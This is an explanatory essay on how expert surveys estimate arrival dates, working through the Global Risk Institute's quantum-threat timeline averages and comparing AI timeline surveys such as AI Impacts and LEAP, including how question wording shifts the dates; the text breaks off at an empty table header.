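# Averaging expert probabilities for the arrival of quantum computers, and whether the method suits AI timelines

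## Expert surveys of arrival dates: the quantum case and the AI case

In an expert survey of arrival dates, specialists judge how likely a technology is to exist by given future years, and the organisers combine the answers into one estimate. Such surveys are useful when a decision depends on a date that nobody can calculate. Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body concerned with risk in the financial sector, has published an annual survey on how soon a quantum computer will be able to break the encryption in common use. Researchers have put similar questions about artificial intelligence (AI) to much larger groups since 2016.

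### What a quantum computer would do to encryption

RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1978, helps protect software updates and bank transactions. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. In the common version, RSA-2048, the product is 2,048 binary digits long, or up to 617 decimal digits (Farkas, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*, 2026). The product is public, and anyone who found the two primes could read the messages it protects. In 1994 Peter Shor described an algorithm that would find them quickly on a quantum computer, a machine that computes with quantum bits, or qubits. A qubit can hold a combination of 0 and 1, while an ordinary bit holds one or the other, but slight disturbances destroy that combination.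 Engineers therefore have to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many faulty physical ones, so a useful machine has to be very large. Specialists call a quantum computer that could break widely used encryption a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), and none exists. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, the best machines of 2026 have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and breaking the elliptic-curve codes behind those two currencies would take at least half a million.

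The date matters already, because an attacker can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once a CRQC exists. Security agencies consider this tactic, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", a leading concern, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats*. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for twenty years is at risk from a machine that arrives in fifteen. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes that run on ordinary phones and computers but should withstand a quantum attack. The US standards agency, NIST, began selecting such codes in 2016 and issued its first standards in 2024, but installing them everywhere will take years more. In comments that the Science Media Centre published as *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* on 3 December 2026, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite said that bodies such as Britain's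 National Cyber Security Centre want the high-priority work finished by January 2031. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematical family behind several NIST standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), still recommended continuing the move to the new codes, because a far smaller quantum machine could break the old ones.

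### The Global Risk Institute survey

Michele Mosca and Marco Piani run the survey and write its reports. Both work at evolutionQ, a security company that Mosca co-founded and heads. The Global Risk Institute wrote in an early summary that experts generally acknowledge that they do not know when a CRQC will arrive, but people who manage cyber risk still need some view of the timing. Mosca's inequality adds the time a bank's data must stay secret to the time its systems will take to replace, and compares the sum with the time until the threat arrives. A bank can work out the first two periods itself but not the third, which the survey is meant to estimate.

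EvolutionQ also sells quantum-safe products, as Mosca and Piani (2024) declare at the front of *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, and customers are easier to find if the threat looks close. This commercial interest probably has little effect on the answers, which come from outside researchers. It could affect who is invited and the tone of the summary, where Mosca and Piani warn that many organisations may already face an "intolerable level of risk". Readers can at least redo the averages, because the report includes the number of respondents who chose each answer.

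Each year Mosca and Piani approach people from a list of more than a hundred leading specialists. They try to keep the original 2019 group so they can track how the same people's views change, and fourteen respondents took part in every survey from 2019 to 2024. The number of respondents fell from 37 in the Global Risk Institute's *2023 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* (2023) to 32 in the next edition and 26 in the latest. Most of the 2024 respondents worked at universities, though a growing share of the academics also had a role in a company.

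The survey's central question has always been how likely it is that someone will build a quantum machine that needs less than a day to find the prime factors of a 2048-bit number. Respondents answer for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, choosing one of seven probability ranges for each period. The survey therefore uses "CRQC" more narrowly than is usual, to mean a machine that can do this one calculation in less than 24 hours. Mosca and Piani chose the task because it is concrete and bears directly on security.

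The survey question's narrow wording leaves out other ways encryption might fail. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the NIST post-quantum standards are unaffected, but they have brought the migration of their own systems forward to the first half of 2027. Such a discovery bears on the survey's question mainly if it makes a quantum attack easier, but a security manager has to consider it either way.

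The seventh and newest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, puts the average chance of a CRQC at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. The lower figure in each pair averages the bottoms of the ranges that respondents chose, and the higher figure averages the tops. The gap between 28% and 49% therefore reflects the width of the answer options, not disagreement among the experts or a margin of error. A year earlier, the ten-year range was 19–34%. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also entitled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, dates the edition to 9 March 2026 and notes that its ten-year estimate is the highest in the series.

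### Arrival distributions, pooling and calibration

To make the vocabulary easier, suppose a town wants to know when a tunnel under its river will open and asks three engineers for the probability that it will be open within 5, 10 and 20 years.

| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First engineer | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Second engineer | 5% | 30% | 60% |
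| Third engineer | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Average | 10% | 35% | 60% |

Each row contains three points on an arrival distribution, a curve that gives, for each future date, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve never falls, since a tunnel that is open within 5 years is also open within 10. Subtracting one point from the next gives the probability that the event happens between those two dates. The first engineer, for example, puts 40% on an opening in years 6 to 10. The curve need not reach 100%, because the event may never happen. The third engineer suspects that the town will run out of money and never finish the tunnel. Some quantum experts reason similarly. One respondent to the 2024 survey refused to go above 50% for any timeframe, because in 20 to 25 years, the respondent argued, either the machine will exist or researchers will have understood what stands in its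 way.

Eliciting a distribution means getting a person to express a belief as a set of probabilities. Few people already have a distribution in mind. They construct an answer when asked, and it can depend on which years the organisers name, which options they offer, and whether they ask for the probability for a fixed date or the date for a fixed probability.

Pooling means merging several people's distributions into one. The bottom row of the table shows the result of the simplest rule, the arithmetic mean, which statisticians call a linear pool. Mosca and Piani use the same rule. A straight line between the last two averages crosses 50% after 16 years, so the town might report "even odds by year 16", a date that none of the three engineers named. Other rules would produce different curves from the same nine numbers.

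Pooling also hides how much the experts disagree. Three engineers who all said 35% would have the same ten-year average as these three, who said 60%, 30% and 15%. Of the 32 quantum experts surveyed in 2024, 15 put the ten-year chance below 5% and 10 put it at about 50% or more. Only seven chose the range from 5% to 30%, which contains most of the pooled estimate of 19–34%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for her other percentages. One tunnel can't show whether an engineer is well calibrated. If it opens in year 8, the first engineer will look wiser than the third, who gave that outcome 15%, but things with a 15% chance do happen. Telling good judgment from luck takes many separate forecasts with known outcomes. Even a well-calibrated forecast may not be useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten,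 a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Answers to the quantum survey's main question can never build up a record like a weather service's, because the first CRQC can arrive only once.

### The AI surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with largely the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round, which had 2,778 respondents, about a hundred times as many as the latest quantum survey. All had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues. The 2022 round drew on two venues and had about a quarter as many participants. The questions cover 39 tasks (such as folding laundry or writing a hit song), a few occupations, and some very broad milestones. One of these milestones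 is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire and gives three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone they are asked about. Grace and colleagues draw a smooth curve through the three points to approximate that person's arrival distribution.

The other source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since the summer of 2025. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. Members of the public also answer, for comparison. The institute sends out new questions monthly and repeats some old ones to track how views change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI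 Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) presents the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that wave, 264 of the experts and superforecasters who responded had also answered the first. LEAP includes both long-term and short-term questions. In the eighth wave, panelists forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist and how well the best model would do on a particular software benchmark by the end of 2026. The short-term questions will be settled soon, and the results can then be used to assess the panel's judgment.

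### The question of transfer

Grace and colleagues already use the linear pool for AI timelines too, taking the mean of the individual researchers' probability curves. It is still an open question whether such an average should be treated as a probability distribution for the arrival of an AI capability, or even of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC).

One reason to treat the two cases differently is that a single computation can show whether the quantum target has been met. The machine must factor the number within a day. No single test would show that machines could do "every task" better than human workers, and reasonable people could argue for years over whether they could. LEAP's organisers therefore asked when a majority of their own panelists would agree that AGI exists, under a two-part definition that covers performance and cost. This question has a definite answer,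 but the answer depends on the panel's future opinions.

The second reason is that quantum experts know more about what remains to be built. Physicists have published calculations of how many qubits an attack on RSA-2048 would need, and companies such as Google and IBM have published roadmaps towards large error-corrected machines. A quantum expert can compare the two and estimate how long the remaining work will take. AI researchers can extrapolate trends, but they have no agreed list of parts that would together amount to HLMI. Grace and colleagues concede that there are "no established methods" for making such judgments well, and that their respondents specialise in AI research rather than forecasting.

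This contrast can be overstated. Quantum experts are not specialists in forecasting either, and one of Mosca and Piani's respondents found the likelihood of a CRQC very hard to estimate because so few engineering efforts have overcome obstacles of similar difficulty. A roadmap lists the steps, but experts still have to guess how long each will take. Survey organisers can apply a better averaging rule to answers they have already collected, but no later calculation can correct for respondents having had different events in mind.

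## How the quantum survey turns answers into a curve

### The question and its seven answers

Mosca and Piani worded their central question, about factoring a 2048-bit number within a day, so that every respondent would picture the same event. They explain that asking when "useful" quantum computers will arrive would have been far too vague. One expert might think of a few dozen physical qubits that beat ordinary machines on a contrived problem, and another might think of thousands of logical qubits used for commercial work. The questionnaire should take less than half an hour, and some busy experts answer only the central question.

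The 24-hour limit matters to some respondents. In the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2021*, Mosca and Piani asked how the answers would change if the machine could take up to a month. One respondent would then have called the event likely within 10 years and very likely within 15, while others thought the extra time made little difference. A machine that needed three weeks would not count under the survey's definition, though it would still concern banks. Respondents also have to allow for machines built in secret, which would count. Ivezic notes that 22 experts commented on undisclosed research in the 2025 survey, and most thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

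Respondents choose one of seven verbal answers, from "extremely unlikely (<1% chance)" to "extremely likely (>99% chance)", rather than writing down a probability. Mosca and Piani treat each answer as a range, or likelihood bin. The bins at the two ends are 1 percentage point wide, while the middle one is 40 points wide, from 30% to 70%. The middle option reads "about 50% chance", so its limits come from the neighbouring answers, "<30%" and ">70%". That is a sensible reading, but someone who believes the chance is 35% has no answer that fits well. Mosca and Piani acknowledge that a respondent who feels the chance is around 25–35% could reasonably choose "<30%" one year and "about 50%" the next without changing their mind.

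They give two reasons for using so few bins. The uncertainty is too large for fine distinctions, and for a very damaging risk it matters more whether the chance rises from below 1% to a few per cent than whether it rises from just under 30% to just over. The second point justifies narrow bins at the bottom of the scale if a risk manager reads the answers one by one. Averaging largely throws that detail away. In a group of 32, a respondent who moves from "<1%" to "<5%" raises the average by an eighth of a point at most, while a move from "<30%" to "about 50%" can raise it by more than a point. The average therefore depends mostly on the widest bins, where the answers are vaguest. (Pooling rules that work with odds preserve more of the detail at the low end.)

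### From answers to averages

Mosca and Piani convert the verbal answers into numbers twice. The optimistic assignment replaces each chosen bin with its highest probability, and the pessimistic assignment replaces it with its lowest. "Optimistic" means earlier arrival, which is worse for anyone with secrets to protect. The table shows both assignments applied to the 2024 answers for the ten-year timeframe.

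| Answer | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Respondents | Sum of lowest | Sum of highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely unlikely (<1%) | 0% | 1% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Very unlikely (<5%) | 1% | 5% | 11 | 11 | 55 |
| Unlikely (<30%) | 5% | 30% | 7 | 35 | 210 |
| Neither likely nor unlikely (about 50%) | 30% | 70% | 5 | 150 | 350 |
| Likely (>70%) | 70% | 95% | 3 | 210 | 285 |
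| Very likely (>95%) | 95% | 99% | 2 | 190 | 198 |
| Extremely likely (>99%) | 99% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 32 | 596 | 1102 |

Dividing the totals by 32 gives 18.6% and 34.4%, which are the published 19% and 34%.

The same calculation can be written as a proportion-weighted average, which multiplies each bin's probability by the share of respondents who chose it and adds up the results. Eleven of the 32 respondents chose "very unlikely", so that bin contributes 11/32 × 5%, or 1.7 percentage points, to the optimistic average. If n_k of the N respondents choose bin k, and the bin stands for probability p_k, the average is the sum of (n_k/N) × p_k over the seven bins. Adding up the probabilities person by person and dividing by N gives the same number, so every respondent counts equally.

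Although each expert's answer counts equally, the high answers make up most of the average. The ten people who put the chance of a CRQC within 10 years at "about 50%" or higher contribute 550 of the 596 points in the pessimistic total, or 92%. The fifteen who put it below 5% contribute 11 points. If all fifteen had called it impossible, the pessimistic average would have fallen by only a third of a percentage point. At five years, three of the 32 experts account for almost four-fifths of the pessimistic total. Mosca and Piani warn that outliers and skewed answers can make the averages hard to interpret.

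The appendix to the 2024 edition contains the counts for every timeframe, and the last two rows below follow from them.

| Answer | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely unlikely (<1%) | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Very unlikely (<5%) | 5 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikely (<30%) | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| About 50% | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Likely (>70%) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
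| Very likely (>95%) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Extremely likely (>99%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Pessimistic average | 5% | 19% | 39% | 60% | 77% |
| Optimistic average | 14% | 34% | 62% | 82% | 92% |

(Elsewhere in the same edition, Mosca and Piani list four "very unlikely" and seven "unlikely" answers for the five-year timeframe, instead of five and six. The appendix counts are evidently the ones they averaged, because the other pair would give an optimistic figure of 15%, not the published 14%.)

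Joining the five points in each of the last two rows produces two arrival distributions, one for each assignment. Mosca and Piani don't ask about 25 years because they doubt that anyone can make such fine distinctions that far ahead, but they add an interpolated value to some charts to keep the time axis even. They also assume an unlisted final answer, "more than 30 years, if ever", which brings everyone's total to 100%. The remaining 8–23% at 30 years therefore covers both the chance that a machine arrives later and the chance that none ever does.

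The wide middle bin can hide differences between a person's estimates for different time spans. Someone who thinks the chance is 35% within 10 years and 65% within 20 would answer "about 50%" both times, so their curve would be flat even though their estimate rises by 30 percentage points. The bins also make it less certain when the probability reaches 50%. With straight lines between the points, the optimistic curve for 2024 crosses 50% after about 13 years and the pessimistic curve after about 18.

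### What the band between the curves measures

If each respondent's own probability lies somewhere in the chosen bin, the average of those probabilities must lie between the two curves. The band between them shows only the limits on that average and has no confidence level. It also doesn't measure disagreement. If all 32 respondents chose "about 50%", the band would run from 30% to 70%, even though everyone had given the same answer. It would run from 49.5% to 50.5% if half chose "<1%" and half chose ">99%", even though the panel would be almost as divided as possible. Mosca and Piani refer readers to separate charts for the spread of opinion.

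Sampling error needs a separate calculation. Suppose each answer is counted as the middle of its bin, so "unlikely" is 17.5% and "about 50%" is 50%. The ten-year average for 2024 is then 26.5%, and the individual answers have a standard deviation of about 32 points. Dividing that by the square root of the number of respondents, also 32, gives a standard error of about 5.6 points. If the respondents were a random sample from a much larger population of experts, a 95% confidence interval for that population's average would run from roughly 15% to 38%. Allowing for the width of the bins too would widen the interval to between just under 10% and almost 50%.

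The respondents are not a random sample, because Mosca and Piani choose whom to invite and some people decline or never reply. The standard error is still a useful minimum for how much the average could vary with the choice of respondents, but it can't reveal a mistake that the whole field shares. Mosca and Piani also draw a curve through the midpoints, but warn that it is not a best estimate.

In 2024 Mosca and Piani tested the effect of the wide bins by inviting respondents to add an exact percentage to each answer. Twelve did. Mosca and Piani plotted these point estimates beside the same respondents' bins and calculated the mean, median and quartiles. They also redrew the main curves with exact figures for the twelve and bins for everyone else. An exact figure is the same under both assignments, so each one narrows the band. They don't treat the exercise as a major finding, because the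 twelve volunteers did not represent the full range of views. That seems right. The other 20 of the 32 experts gave no exact figure, and the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022) had already raised the possibility that some would prefer to give a range.

### The trend since 2019

The first survey was small. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, report that 22.7% of its experts thought a machine that breaks RSA-2048 was likely or highly likely by 2030, and 50% thought so for 2035. Those percentages are consistent with 5 and 11 people out of 22. Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2020*, described a shift in opinion within the first year. By 2021 the panel had more than doubled to 47, of whom 46 answered the central question.

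The table below groups the ten-year answers since then. The counts for 2023 come from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, and those for 2025 follow from figures Ivezic quotes.

| Edition | Respondents | Below 5% | 5–30% | About 50% | Above 70% | Ten-year average | Pessimistic 15-year average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 46 | 24 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 17% to about 33% | 38% |
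| 2022 | 40 | 20 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 10–27% | 31% |
| 2023 | 37 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 17–31% | 33% |
| 2024 | 32 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 19–34% | 39% |
| 2025 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 28–49% | 51% |

Changes in the panel complicate comparisons between years. The average probability of arrival within ten years rose from 2019 to 2021, but Mosca and Piani found that it fell among the 21 people who had answered all three surveys. The overall rise came from people who had joined the panel. At 15 years and beyond, the 21 regulars' estimates did rise, so the panel's growth does not explain the whole trend.

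In 2022 the averages dropped. The fall at ten years was about 6 points, using the middle of each bin, which is close to its standard error, so it may be due to chance. Mosca and Piani suggested that the 2021 answers might have been "extra optimistic", which would match what respondents said in the two years about funding and social conditions. In 2023 some respondents said they had become gloomier. One expected the leading kind of superconducting qubit to run into trouble with scaling very soon, and others pointed to the economic and political situation. Mosca and Piani judged that part of the shift was real and part came from changes in the panel, because the estimates of the 18 people who had answered every survey changed less.

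Ivezic reports that Mosca and Piani now see the 2022–23 dip as a correction after the pandemic, when venture capital tightened and some research programmes paused. They see the 2025 figures as a return to the earlier trend, with some acceleration. Respondents credited several advances, including Google's Willow processor, on which a logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical one. They also cited a sharp fall in the estimated number of qubits needed for the attack. These advances could plausibly have changed respondents' minds, although no survey can measure how much each contributed.

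Comparisons between surveys also have to account for a deadline that gets later each year. "Within 10 years" meant by about 2029 in the first survey and by about 2034 in the sixth. An expert who always expected the machine in 2036 should therefore give a higher ten-year probability each year. Repeating the same probability means postponing the expected date. One respondent in 2023 had given roughly the same figures since 2019 and said the postponement was intentional.

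The optimistic ten-year average rose from 34% to 49% in 2025, partly because the ten-year window ended a year later. A straight line between the 2024 points for 10 and 15 years gives an estimate of 23–40% for 11 years ahead. If the same people had learned nothing and answered again a year later, the optimistic figure should therefore have risen by nearly 6 of the 15 points. The date of even odds moved much less than the 15-point rise suggests. Counted from each edition's publication, it moved from late 2037 to mid-2036 on the optimistic curve, and from mid-2042 to about the start of 2041 on the pessimistic one.

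The survey's pessimistic average for about 2036 fell from 38% in 2021, when that date was 15 years ahead, to 28% in the 2025 edition, when it was 10 years ahead. Ivezic reports that Mosca and Piani recognise the higher early estimates for the mid-2030s but caution against taking them as evidence of a slowdown. The caution is reasonable, given how much the panel has changed. Still, the fall contrasts with headlines that have described a threat coming closer.

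### Whether a few respondents could have caused the 2025 jump

Ivezic has a more basic objection to the annual comparison. With only 26 respondents and such wide bins, he argues, two or three people who change bins can produce headline-grabbing changes in the average, so it is hard to tell a real shift in opinion from noise. He gives the jump from 34% to 49% as his example. (He also writes that the pessimistic figure rose from 14% to 28%. The 14% is a slip: it is the optimistic figure for five years in the 2024 edition. The pessimistic ten-year figure was 19%, so it rose by 9 points.)

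If the panel is fixed, three people changing their answers could not have produced the 15-point jump. When one of 26 people moves from "unlikely" to "about 50%", that person's value in the optimistic assignment goes from 30% to 70%, and the average rises by 40/26, or about 1.5 points. A 15-point rise would take about ten such moves. Even the largest possible move, from "<1%" to ">99%", adds only 3.8 points, so three people could add at most about 11 points.

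His objection is stronger against the smaller changes of earlier years. In their summary of the sixth edition, Mosca and Piani stress that the optimistic ten-year average rose from 27% to 31% in 2023 and to 34% in 2024. Three or four moves between neighbouring bins would be enough to produce either rise, and Mosca and Piani say that respondents near a boundary may switch more or less at random.

The panel changed in 2025, however. It had six fewer members than the year before, and the number of people who put the ten-year chance below 5% fell from 15 to 7, while the number above 70% rose only from five to six. If six of the fifteen sceptics had dropped out and nobody else had changed an answer, the optimistic average would have risen from 34% to about 42%, half of the published rise. If three other people had also moved from below 30% to "about 50%" or higher, and one from "very likely" to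 "extremely likely", the counts would match those of 2025. Ivezic's "two or three individuals" is therefore nearly right once departures from the panel are taken into account.

The counts don't show that six sceptics left the panel. If six people had left the 2024 panel at random, the chance that all six came from its fifteen sceptics would be about 1 in 180. Probably some people joined, some left, and some revised their views after reading the year's technical papers. A rough significance test is also inconclusive. The ten-year average, calculated from bin midpoints, rose from 26.5% to about 38%, and two separate random samples from a population whose opinions had not changed would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The test treats the two panels as independent, but many of the same people presumably answered both times, which should make chance differences smaller.

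The unequal bins don't explain the jump either, because it also appears on a scale with equal steps. Until 2023 Mosca and Piani also calculated an "average sentiment", which numbers the seven answers from 1 to 7. On that scale the ten-year average was 2.6 in 2022, 2.7 in 2023 and 2.9 in 2024, and the 2025 counts put it between 3.3 and 3.6. The answers clearly changed, but only a comparison of the people who took part in both years would show whether individual experts changed their minds. Mosca and Piani made such comparisons in earlier editions with their groups of regular respondents.

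## How the wording of the question moves AI dates

A single calculation can settle whether a quantum computer has met the survey's target, but high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has no comparable test. Somebody would have to list every task people do, try machines on each, and compare the quality and cost of the work with a human worker's. Nobody could finish such a list, so each respondent has to imagine their own rough test.

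### Desk work without plumbing

Besides HLMI, the AI Impacts surveys include one other broad milestone, the full automation of labor (FAOL), which is the point when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that does all desk work better and more cheaply than people but can't mend a leaking pipe would reach neither milestone, because plumbing is both a task and an occupation.

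Under other definitions the answer is less clear. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that set the bar at machines outperforming the median paid worker in more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Whether desk work reaches that share depends on whether one counts tasks by number, hours or wages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, raises the same difficulty by defining AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people across many fields.

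LEAP's organisers avoided the plumbing problem by leaving physical work out of their definition of AGI. They define it as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as human labour. The table applies each definition to the desk worker and to two other machines.

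| Definition | All desk work, cheaply, but no plumbing | All work, at ten times a person's cost | All work, cheaply, but nobody may sell it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | No | No | Yes |
| FAOL | No | No | Yes |
| 2019 survey | Depends how one counts tasks | Yes | Yes |
| RAND's AGI | Depends how one values work | Yes | Yes |
| LEAP's AGI | Yes | No | No |

A researcher who expects software to improve quickly and robots slowly could answer 2030 for LEAP's AGI and 2060 for HLMI. Someone who compared the two answers without reading the definitions would mistake the thirty-year gap for a disagreement. Wording doesn't explain every dispute, though. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

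It's less clear how closely respondents read these clauses. In 2019, respondents given the looser definition, with its 90% threshold, put even odds on reaching it by 2060. Zhang and colleagues used the same method to reanalyse the 2016 survey, which had the stricter HLMI wording, and got 2058, though the easier target should have brought the earlier date. In 2019 they also put the strict wording to 49 of the 2016 respondents again, and that group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. The looser definition may therefore have brought the date forward by 16 years or made hardly any difference.

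### Every task against every occupation

The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives much better evidence, because the organisers assigned participants at random to the HLMI question or the FAOL question (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). They wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered each $50, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% replied. Grace and colleagues checked whether people with particular opinions had been less likely to take part, and found nothing likely to change the results much. The HLMI question received 1,714 answers and the FAOL question 774. The organisers told both groups to consider what machines could do and to ignore whether anyone would use them.

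The pooled curve for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, and the one for FAOL reaches it in 2116. The 10% dates are closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and perhaps a little earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. For any given year, the probability of FAOL should be at least as high as that of HLMI. The survey results are the reverse. HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047, while Adamczewski (2024) calculates in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the FAOL curve doesn't reach even 20% until 2051. The gap also appears in the answers before any curve is fitted. Among the people who gave a probability for the next 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

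The gap was already 75 years in the first survey, in 2016. It was 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. In 2023, the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" changed the date by about five times as much.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, but this can't explain much. Even if every such disruption ruled out FAOL by 2047, respondents would have to give disruption a probability above 60% to bring a 50% chance of FAOL below 20%, and few can have thought disruption that likely.

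Respondents' own examples are evidence against the idea that they thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Before the FAOL question, the organisers asked each person to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. The largest group of answers (91) fell under computing and mathematics and the next largest (77) under the sciences, followed by health care, management and the arts. Few of these jobs would strike people as hard to automate mainly because they require physical work.

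The request for a hard example may explain a good part of the gap. Before dating the automation of all occupations, people in the FAOL group gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a late occupation they had named themselves. Someone who has just said that mathematicians won't be automated until 2090 can't give an earlier date for all occupations. Nobody asked the HLMI group for the hardest task. The organisers could test this explanation by asking some of the HLMI group to name a late task first, and then comparing their dates with those from the rest of the group.

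Respondents may also have taken FAOL to mean that machines had actually replaced workers, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the question expressly excludes. This is only weak evidence that respondents did the same, because language models drafted most of the RAND text before people checked it. AI Impacts probably didn't draft the question carelessly, since its *FAQ* says that it tests questions on people who think aloud while answering. AI Impacts held a fourth round of the survey in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025.

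Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and merges the answers with equal weight. His combined curve, which uses medians instead of the linear pool, gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. His practical reason for merging them is that, of seven papers he found that quoted either result, six gave only HLMI and none gave only FAOL. Most readers of those papers therefore never learned about the later FAOL date.

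But it's hard to say which event the merged curve describes. If the two questions are about the same event, the curve averages two incompatible answers, and the truth may not lie between them. The curve doesn't give the arrival distribution of either event if the questions are about different ones. Adamczewski concedes that part of the spread in the answers comes from the wording, and that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". It seems better to print the two curves side by side, even though this won't satisfy a planner who wants one date.

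### When the panel is also the judge

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. In the spring of 2026 the median expert said 80%. Assuming such a majority does form, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

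The year 2050 is easy to misquote, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This is rough, since it treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all.)

Both dates are later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. The LEAP panel had also seen two and a half more years of progress. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, because different people answered and the organisers pooled their answers differently. But it does suggest that readers should check what each AI forecast covers before ranking them by date.

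When a question asks about a panel's vote, respondents have to forecast the panel's judgement as well as the technology. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2050. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that the panel would fail to recognise AGI if it existed, and a 10% chance that it would wrongly announce AGI if it didn't. Her probability that a majority will say AGI exists is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. She also has to guess who will be voting, since the institute announced LEAP as a three-year project and a panel in 2050 might have different standards. The definition can vary even within one document. A footnote in the institute's own summary describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, while the question itself set the threshold at the 90th percentile.

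An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute in 2025. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The organisers asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

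An expected share of votes is different from a probability. One panelist may be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another may see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it. Both will write 23%, but the first thinks that "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote. The two quantities are the same only if a panelist expects the vote to be unanimous and correct.

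A reader of the report raised the problem on a web forum, and the blogger titotal explained it at length in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had already accepted a smaller criticism, that "rapid" only had to be the best match of the three, when it corrected its text in December 2025 to describe the 23% as the expected share of panelists. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the mistake because respondents give the probability of a majority.

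The exchange also showed how differently people can read the same paragraph. One critic thought even the slow scenario came close to AGI, while one of the survey's authors replied that some respondents believed that scenario had already come true.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question at random. For HLMI, half of the respondents estimated how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed-years questions). The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probabilities questions). Each person saw only one form, to avoid confusion. The table shows the median answers about HLMI, which Adamczewski took from the raw data.

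| Fixed-years question | Median answer | Fixed-probabilities question | Median answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
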